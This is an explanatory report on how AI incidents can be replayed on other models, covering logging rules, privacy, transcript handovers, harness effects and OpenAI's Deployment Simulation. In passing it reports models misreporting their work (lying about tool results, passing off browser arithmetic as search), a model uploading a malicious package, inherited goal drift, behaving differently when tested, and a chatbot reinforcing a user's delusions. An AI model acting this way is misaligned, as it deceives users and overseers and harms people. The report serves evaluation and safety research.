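In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the machine sensed and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it had caused an accident. They also argued that a recorder is only useful as part of an investigation process that the public can trust.

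A log that explains the original machine's behavior may not be enough to replay the incident on a different machine, which also needs the inputs the original received. For example, a robot's log might contain its conclusion that the path ahead was clear, but a substitute robot would need the camera images because it might interpret them differently. These inputs are easier to record for language-model agents, since much of their input is text that a harness can copy exactly.

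Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan applied the idea to agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They point out that existing incident reports rely largely on public information and so leave out sensitive but useful material, such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. They sort the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. In the refund case, a misleading tool definition would be a contextual factor, and misreading 4417 as 4471 would be a cognitive one.

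To tell these causes apart, they want developers and businesses using agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. They also consider access to the system itself, which a baseline rerun would require. They aim to explain incidents, so they don't fully specify what a replay needs, but a company that followed their advice would have most of the material.

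### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, although they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

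Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. After disclosing its first three incidents in July 2026, Anthropic found a fourth in August, from a test in January. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and staff came across the transcripts while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These were internal tests, not high-risk systems under the Act, but a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it.

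Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This helps with replay because it gives investigators some chance of finding the original system intact for a baseline rerun, though the provider can still change it after reporting.

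Articles 12 and 19 were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks. Article 73 relies on the same definition of high risk, so in practice it largely depends on these dates too. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 doesn't list the prompts, tool definitions or settings that the log must contain. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging, is meant to give companies a common way to describe logged events.

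The main US state laws on advanced AI focus on reporting incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. A California report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, which is enough information to alert the state but not to replay the incident.

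### Who gets to see the logs

Testing another company's agent on the refund log usually means sending a customer's messages and purchase records to that company's servers. European privacy law restricts such sharing and requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. The log may also contain the shop's fraud rules or a supplier's prices, and the original vendor may regard its instructions and tool designs as trade secrets. If the log records a security incident, a full transcript can also show readers how to carry out the attack.

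Removing the sensitive parts of a log is the simplest way to protect them, but it also changes the input to the replay. Replacing a customer's name with "Customer A" probably won't affect which order an agent refunds, but if both order numbers become "[number]", the agent can't use them to tell the orders apart, and the test no longer works. Substituting two other similar numbers would be safer, and the shop could check the edit by running the original agent on both versions of the log.

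In the AISI investigation of Mythos 5, even names could matter, because the model had to judge whether the person it was attacking was real. Järviniemi and colleagues report that a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyze the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group had redacted copies. All the published results came from the unredacted versions. The researchers could also read the full reasoning of every model they analyzed, which vendors don't always give to ordinary customers. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other but published separate analyses, and AISI said it was giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

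Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own four incidents goes further. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. The wider access matters because an investigator who sees only the transcripts a company selected can't tell whether the company overlooked others, as Anthropic did. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first account, which had relied too heavily on the model's statements that its targets were simulated.

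Anthropic publicly released the transcript of one of these incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Outside researchers can check Anthropic's reading of the events and try parts of the transcript on other models. They don't have the outside computers as they were at the time, so they would need a simulator to continue the incident from the middle. As with public heart recordings, developers can also train on a public transcript, deliberately or by accident, so a later model might behave well in a test partly because it has seen the case before.

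These arrangements depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and most incidents never receive this much attention. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incident Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository collect reports about incidents, not the agents' inputs. Some of these reports also leave the severity of the harm unclear. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated ten types of harm for each. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MIT suggests incomplete reports as one reason, along with differences in the reviewers' experience and categories that require judgment. Ten incidents are a small sample, but a report that doesn't make clear how bad the harm was is unlikely to contain the agent's exact instructions.

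An experimenter could still build a scenario from such a report, filling the gaps with guesses, and use it to test how systems handle that type of situation. Some researchers who can't get private logs use public collections of chats, but those rarely contain the incident in question.

Aviation has a more settled compromise between privacy and investigation. US law bars the NTSB from publicly releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the agency publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. A party to a lawsuit can obtain the recording only if a judge has reviewed it privately and found that a fair trial requires it, and the judge must then restrict its use. Investigators still get the full recording, and pilots have some assurance that it won't be broadcast.

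Agent logs have no comparable protection in US law. In the copyright case by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A business that expects a court to demand its logs has a reason to keep fewer, and OpenTelemetry's defaults already make that easy.

Copying the cockpit rule would solve only part of the problem. A published transcript can explain an air accident to the public, but an outsider who wants to replay an agent incident needs the exact inputs. The company holding the log, or an investigator it trusts, could instead run the substitute systems and publish only the results. The customer's messages would stay private if the substitute could run on the investigator's own computers. That is possible with open-weight models, but the shop would probably need a contract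 with the vendor before testing a commercial agent this way.

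## How can inputs recorded from one system be given to another built differently?

Even if a shop has a complete refund log and permission to use it, the log contains text written for one particular agent. Another company's agent may have different tools, expect a different message format, or reject part of the recording. Someone has to convert the log, and the conversion can remove the cause of the original error or introduce a new error.

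### Tools, instructions and formats

Suppose the original agent's refund tool takes only an order number, while the substitute's also requires an amount. To repeat the mistake of refunding £310 for a £40 kettle, the substitute would have to enter the amount itself, and it might notice the error. The experimenter could remove this advantage by giving it the original's tool, but an unfamiliar tool can be a handicap. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how the coding product Cursor deals with this. OpenAI's models were trained to edit files by writing patches, while Anthropic's were trained to replace one piece of text with another. Each can use the other's format, but doing so takes more reasoning and produces more mistakes. When the model is switched mid-conversation, Cursor also has to steer the new one away from tools that appear in the history but that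 it doesn't have.

Some tools don't transfer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error on most platforms if a request includes the previous version of Anthropic's tool for operating a computer. Anyone replaying an incident recorded with that version would first have to rewrite the tool's definition.

Instructions cause a subtler problem because models interpret them differently. Heule and Katz find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude copes better with imprecise ones. If the shop told its agent to "refund the customer's latest order", a tolerant model might take this to mean the order the customer was complaining about. A literal one would refund the coffee machine because it was ordered last. That would be a real risk for a shop planning to keep its old instructions, but it is little evidence of how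 the new agent would behave with instructions written for it.

Message formats differ in ways that are easy to miss. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* recommends labeling each earlier message from GPT-5.5 as either commentary or a final answer. Without the labels, a remark like "Let me look up your orders" can count as the final answer, and the run may stop early. An experimenter who missed this would record that the substitute model had avoided the wrong refund. Gemini 3 models require an encrypted signature on recent tool calls, which another company's log won't contain. Google's *Thought signatures* gives a dummy value that skips the check, but strongly discourages inserting calls that Gemini didn't make. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that starts the model's reply for it, so a branch point has to fall between messages.

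Length limits are also hard to compare, because models divide text into tokens differently. A history of 900,000 tokens fits in a window of one million, but if the substitute's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens for the same text, the history grows to 1.08 million and must be shortened. Cutting the oldest messages might remove the shop's refund policy, which the original agent could read.

If the customer had attached a photo of the cracked kettle, a model that reads only text would need a description. "A cracked kettle" would identify the item for the model, which would no longer have to work it out from the photo, while "a damaged appliance" could refer to either order. Transcribing a phone call raises the same problem, since the software might mishear "forty-four seventeen". Sometimes another model reads the image instead. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a large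 comparison of models and harnesses, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on some tasks that included images. In four tasks with one of the harnesses, DeepSeek's service sent the images to a different model, so those scores don't measure V4 Pro alone.

Safety filters are often part of the product rather than the model, and they can either hide a model's bad decisions or make the model look worse. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 33% of cases in Google's harness and 18% in an independent one. The paper attributes the gap to the "fail-open" safety design of Google's harness, which lets an action go ahead when a check fails.

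### Reasoning that can't be passed on

Many models reason privately before they reply, and this reasoning may contain the cause of an incident. The shop's agent might have decided in its reasoning that order 4471 was the kettle, without mentioning this in its messages. OpenAI shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning but not the original text. It also gives them an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which their software sends back with the next request. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that providers send this copy because the customer's software, not the server, often stores the conversation between requests.

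On recent Claude models, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* ties each encrypted block of reasoning to everything that came before it and to the models that can read it. If a new model can't read a block, Anthropic's interface drops the block and processes the request without an error. For example, an Opus 5.5 incident replayed on Fable 5.2 would keep its original reasoning, but a Fable 5.2 incident replayed on Opus 5.5 would lose it, because Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's reasoning. The interface's response lists the dropped blocks, so an experimenter can see what was lost.

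Reasoning from several of the newest Claude models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an outside investigator reruns the incident from a separate account, even the original model won't have its own earlier reasoning, and the baseline will be inaccurate.

Redaction causes the same loss. If someone replaces the customer's name early in the log, the later reasoning blocks no longer match the text before them, and the interface either returns an error or drops them. According to the customer help page for Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule is meant to stop people from copying Claude's abilities into other models, because editing the earlier text was a way to get Claude to print its reasoning. The defense is reasonable, but it also makes legitimate replays harder.

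It is unclear how much the missing reasoning matters. *AgentBaton* (2026) tested mid-task handovers between stronger and weaker models. When GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 handed over to a weaker model, putting the transcript directly into the weaker model's context usually worked better than giving it a log file to consult. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which hides its full reasoning, the results were mixed. The paper suggests that the missing reasoning may partly explain the mixed results, but it didn't test this separately.

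### Cameras and lidar in different places

The same problem arises in driving when cars have cameras at different heights. Suppose one car has a camera on its roof, two meters up, and another has one behind the windshield at 1.3 meters. Ten meters ahead is a parked car 1.5 meters high, and two meters beyond it stands a child of the same height. The roof camera can see about the top ten centimeters of the child over the parked car, but the windshield camera can't see the child at all. If engineers gave the roof recording to software designed for the windshield camera, the software would react to a child that its own camera would have missed.

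Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has the same difficulty. Moving the unit changes which surfaces the pulses reach, and different units send out different patterns of beams.

Engineers try to solve this by building a three-dimensional model of the scene, as Cao and colleagues did, and calculating what sensors in the new positions would have recorded. This works best when the original sensors recorded everything the new ones would. If a parked car hides a child from a low camera but not from one on the roof, the roof recording contains enough to produce the lower view. The lower camera's recording contains no trace of the child, so the child can't be reconstructed in the roof view. In Cao and colleagues' tests, switching from real to generated images barely changed a planner's score, but that comparison didn't involve a different camera height or a different lidar.

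Another option is to skip the sensor data and give the software a list of objects and their positions. Any planner can use such a list after some conversion. However, the list may include the original system's detection errors, and using it hides any that the substitute would make. For instance, Apollo's failure to recognize a motorcycle at dusk would not show up in a test where the motorcycle was already on the list.

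### When another model's words appear as the substitute's own

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. If an experimenter copies the original agent's transcript directly, that agent's messages are labeled as the substitute's own, which researchers call *prefilling*. The substitute might detect that it didn't write these messages, or it might continue any mistakes they contain.

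Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the first possibility with harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. Afterward they asked the model whether it had written all of its side of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 spotted 34% of inserted reasoning, 35% of inserted openings to a reply, and 9% of inserted complete earlier messages. It never wrongly disowned its own text. It often returned to its usual preference without recognizing the insertion, including in 28% of the trials with a complete earlier message.

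The rates looked much higher when the inserted history showed an agent misbehaving. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of these histories. But Wang and colleagues had no examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving that badly, so they couldn't check whether it would also have denied writing those. There is reason to suspect it would, because the later Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything on ordinary coding tasks, including most of its own successful work. Formatting also helped Opus 4.5 identify some transcripts as inserted. Inspect had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when reloading them, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue.

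When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never said that their history had been tampered with, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also describes the ability to notice tampering as inconsistent and shallow. The bigger concern for replays is that foreign text changes what the model does without the model mentioning it, since probably few replays will fail because the model points out the tampering.

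Errors in the history can make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected, so this may be less of a problem for replays on current agents, most of which reason. But keeping a running total is very different from deciding whether to trust an earlier claim about a customer's order.

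A model that continues from another model's recorded history can also pick up its misconduct. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave several models a history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal when they worked alone, but they drifted when they continued from this history. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal. Results for most of the others varied a lot between runs.

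A conversation history written by another model can affect how well a model performs, even when nothing in the history is obviously wrong. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models write the last turn of one another's conversations, and compared each result with a conversation that the same model had written throughout. On a test of following accumulated instructions, GPT-5-nano did 13 percentage points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5's turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano's. About a quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect. On a second test, about a passage, models sometimes stuck to earlier answers even though they could still check the passage.

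Text written by another system can therefore bias a replay in either direction. The substitute may repeat the original's mistake about order 4471, or it may detect something unusual and check more carefully than it would check its own work. Khraishi and colleagues' comparison suggests running the substitute from the beginning as a control, until it reaches the same two orders on its own, and comparing its error rate there with its error rate when it continues from the original's transcript.

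Rewriting the history in the substitute's style also makes it harder to notice. When Wang and colleagues based the inserted text on five examples of Opus 4.5's own answers, the model's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. But rewriting changes the recording, and a reworded note might no longer be misleading in the same way.

### Four ways to hand over

An experimenter can give the second system the transcript word for word, translate it into that system's format, summarize it, or restart from the original task.

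| Handover | What stays the same | Whom it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript | Every recorded word | The original system and others built like it |
| Translated transcript | The events and their order | The substitute, if the translation clears up a confusing detail |
| Neutral summary | The facts that the writer selected | Any system that would otherwise have missed what the summary points out |
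| Restart | The task and starting conditions | The substitute, because it may never reach the difficult choice |

These tendencies have exceptions. A good transcript from a stronger model can help a weaker substitute, as GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain shows. In an incident, though, the transcript usually comes from a system that was about to make a mistake.

A translation should change as little as possible, since even renaming a field from "latest order" to "order to refund" could remove the cause of the incident.

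A summary gives its writer more influence. A writer who notes that "The customer has two orders, numbers 4417 and 4471, which are easy to confuse" is being accurate and neutral in tone, but is practically telling the substitute what to watch for. One format can also easily contain help that the others lack. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compared several ways of giving six models the history of a task. In its file-work tasks, only the structured version included the names of the required output fields, so any advantage it had there might come from those names.

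Summaries can also lose information. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tests 36 situations in which a summary could preserve facts but drop the limits attached to them. Reminders about an agent's permitted scope also faded in some of the 2026 security incidents. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) sensibly guards against such losses by copying each of the user's requests word for word and summarizing only the previous model's work. Who writes the summary may also matter, so *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the full transcript with summaries written by the outgoing model and by the incoming one.

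Restarting the task avoids giving the new model another system's text, but it also discards useful work. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over unfinished tasks with either only the code the previous agent had left or notes on what that agent had done. The notes raised the share of tasks solved by 1.7 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the new model, and cut the typical number of steps by 30% to 46%. A substitute that restarts may fail only because it runs out of time, which is different from making a safe decision.

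The baseline rerun has to use the same form of input as the substitute's run. Suppose the original agent picks the wrong order in 10% of runs from the verbatim transcript but 3% from a summary, and the substitute picks it in 2% from the same summary. Comparing 10% with 2% would make the substitute look far safer, but seven of the eight percentage points come from using the summary. For most replays, the best starting point seems to be a minimal translation that leaves the customer's messages and the tool results unchanged, with a restart as a second test.

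### Choosing the branch point

The simplest way to avoid handing over a mistake is to branch before the original system made it, which requires finding where the mistake occurred. Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, and tests methods for finding it on 184 failed runs with labeled errors. Who and When, a benchmark from 2025, uses a stricter definition, under which correcting the decisive step must turn the failure into a success. The best method in its original tests found the right step only about 14% of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels as costly and often ambiguous, so they are an imperfect standard for judging these methods.

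An example from *AgenTracer* (2025) shows why it is hard to find the step where a failure began. A team of agents gave a wrong answer after one of them downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake only became apparent at step 11. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, attributed the failure to an error in running code at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested that the error at step 6 might have a deeper cause, and AgenTracer's specially trained model identified step 2. If an experimenter had branched at step 6, every substitute system would have started with the wrong file.

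*DoVer* (2025) treats a suspected step as a hypothesis and tests it by intervening in the run. Shah's method of resampling steps from the original model uses much the same idea. Suppose the shop reruns its agent from three points. The agent refunds the wrong order in 4% of runs from the customer's first message, 10% from just after the lookup, and 96% from just after a note calling 4471 the kettle. The jump from 10% to 96% shows that the note almost settles the outcome, so a substitute should take over before the note. This method takes more runs than asking a model to read the log, but it measures how likely the error is from each point, which the experimenter needs to know.

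Some failures have no single decisive step. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared how closely successful and failed runs of the same tasks followed the usual sequence of tool calls. There was no clear difference 10%, 25% or even 50% of the way through. The gap grew gradually, and each unusual call made another more likely. For such incidents, error rates from several branch points would be more informative than an argument about which step was decisive.

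A test of whether the substitute would have caused a harm it can't undo also has to branch before that harm. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) calls an action *irreversible* when the agent can't restore the previous state with the information it has. If nobody can reinstate the coffee machine's canceled shipment, a branch after the refund call tests only how the substitute handles the aftermath.

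Branching very early gives the substitute more time to diverge from the incident, so fewer runs will reach the choice the experimenter wants to study.

### Whose harness should the substitute use?

An experimenter can test another model in the original model's harness or in the one the new model's vendor supplies. This choice can change which model looks better. Li and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses that work with all of them, and also tested GPT and Claude in their vendors' harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, two of the models solved the following numbers of tasks out of 63.

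| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| The vendor's own | 31 | 35 |

Each task counted only once, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for its 19-task deficit in PI. The vendor's harness wasn't reliably the best choice. Claude got its own highest score with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but GPT never got its own highest score with Codex.

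Small design choices explain part of this. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs across two of the benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. GPT usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. In an incident replay, a run that ended this way might count as safe even though the model never reached the dangerous choice.

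Some comparisons are less sensitive to the harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks in three harness settings, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software bugs in one harness and 34% in another, a larger gap than the spread between models in either harness.

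Those studies measure ability, but an incident replay is usually about conduct. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) is more relevant because it tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules. One Qwen model complied in 93.6% of cases when the harness included a reviewer, the highest rate of the four. When it had to search for the policy, it complied in 82.1%, the lowest of the four. The models' scores were close enough that their exact ranking is uncertain, but the Qwen model's drop was statistically significant.

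The right harness depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A buyer choosing between products should test each one in the harness they would buy. An investigator asking whether the original model was at fault should put the substitute model in the original's harness, because something in that harness, such as a misleading tool definition, may have caused the incident. A neutral harness would treat the models more evenly, but it might leave out that cause.

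Where possible, it helps to run the substitute in both the original agent's harness and its own. Suppose the original agent errs in 10% of runs, and the substitute errs in 12% in the original's harness but only 2% in its own. The new product is safer, but probably not because of the new model. The shop might get most of the benefit by fixing its old tool definitions, and could check this by running its original model in the new harness.

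Giving the substitute its "best" harness is hard. Heule and Katz say that Cursor spends weeks tuning its harness for each new model, and an experimenter is unlikely to do that for every substitute. The harness in which the substitute solves the most tasks may also not be the one in which it takes the fewest harmful actions. If the experimenter tries several harnesses and reports only the one with the lowest error rate, the substitute gets several chances to look safe while the original gets only one. The experimenter should therefore choose the harness before seeing any results.

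## How well do replayed conversations predict and compare model behaviour?

Chat conversations are easier to replay on another model than agent tasks, because most consist only of text. In August 2025, The New York Times replayed parts of a ChatGPT conversation on other companies' chatbots to find out whether they would have failed in the same way.

The conversation was between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area. Over 21 days that May, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. Hill and Freedman (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, tested how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would have continued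 the conversation.

This was a next-response replay. According to the method note, which DT Next reprinted with the article, each model received fewer than 20 messages from Brooks and ChatGPT, ending with one from Brooks, and wrote the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where they entered the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, all three chatbots affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

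The result suggests that the fault wasn't specific to ChatGPT, but the article doesn't state how many entry points Hill and Freedman used or whether they repeated any runs. The excerpts were tiny compared with the full conversation of more than 5,000 exchanges, and they included ChatGPT's flattering replies. Those replies may have led the other models to continue in the same style, as other models' text did in the prefilling experiments. The test also used the developers' interface instead of the ordinary apps, so it compared models more than products.

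Gemini also ended Brooks's delusion. When he described the theory to it in a new conversation, it rated the chance that the theory was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Hill and Freedman attribute this to Gemini receiving the whole story in one message, without the long buildup. Gemini would therefore have looked safe in a test that began with a fresh question, but it looked no better than ChatGPT in the one that began mid-conversation.

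*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) varied how much conversation history models received. According to 404 Media, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with worsening delusions and gave five models the same conversation at three levels of accumulated context. Human raters scored the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were high on risk and low on safety, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were in a separate tier, so a delusional history doesn't lead every model to respond unsafely.

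Both tests began with a conversation that had already gone wrong, so neither could measure how often a model would reinforce someone's delusions in ordinary use. That would require a sample of ordinary conversations.

### Forecasting from old conversations

OpenAI's method for this is called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes its five steps.

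1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next reply.
3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. **Grade.** Have another model label each reply for every tracked behavior. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
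5. **Check.** After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

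They tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful ways of relating to the user, such as reinforcing delusional beliefs, as ChatGPT did with Brooks. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

Williams and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI reported that the median error across the forecasts was also 1.5, and that the worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included both typical errors and much larger ones. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

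| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools. Its worst prediction was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The replay predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it tripled, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

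On the main statistical test, Deployment Simulation did no better than a simpler forecast that each new model will behave like the last one. It was closer than the simpler forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those larger changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model. But the company can't know in advance which rates will change that much, so it can't trust the replay only for those.

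Deployment Simulation predicted changes in harmful content better than OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. Those prompts can show whether a new model handles them better than its predecessor did, but they aren't a representative sample of what people ask.

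OpenAI's researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Both mistakes had favored Deployment Simulation.

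### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model than with the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, in effect a very large baseline rerun. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any gap beyond chance between the replayed and actual rates had to come from the simulation.

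They then compared GPT-5.4's replies in those conversations with its replies in conversations taken from GPT-5.2. The simulation was the same in both, so any difference was due to the conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without its flaws, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this.

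This is encouraging for OpenAI, because fixing software is easier than predicting users. It also shows that replaying an incident without a baseline can be misleading. Someone who compared the forecast of 1.7 with GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11 would have concluded that the new model had almost stopped calculator hacking.

The age of the conversations may matter too. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, so the cause isn't clear. But the finding suggests that last week's conversations may give better forecasts than a sample from several months.

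The audit step had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulated release would have revealed it beforehand. They ran this test afterward, and it covered only one fairly common behavior. Still, the audit didn't require anyone to think of calculator hacking in advance, and nothing in the older conversations pointed to it.

### Whether models recognize a replay

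A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. To measure how recognizable the replays were, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of conventional tests. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

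The researchers also looked for signs that the model was thinking about being graded or monitored. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the real one. This low rate is a strong advantage of replaying real chats, since the user's messages are genuine and only the last reply is new.

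Agents are harder to replay because the tools also have to respond. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last stage of each with GPT-5.5. A tool simulator supplied the results. It had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could return the recorded result for an identical command;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
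- a searchable collection of results from other tasks;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and simulated endings of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

An ending can look real and still contain a false result, so comparing rates of misbehavior is a more important check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the original traffic. This supports using the simulator to forecast behavior in ordinary coding work. But the original run is less helpful when the new model takes a very different path, which may be the path of interest in an incident replay.

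### Later forecasts

OpenAI now reports these replays in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. The GPT-5.5 card already included estimates based on OpenAI's ordinary traffic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran both the new model and its predecessor from the same prefixes and compared the two simulated rates. This design is better for comparing models because a flaw that affects both equally largely cancels out.

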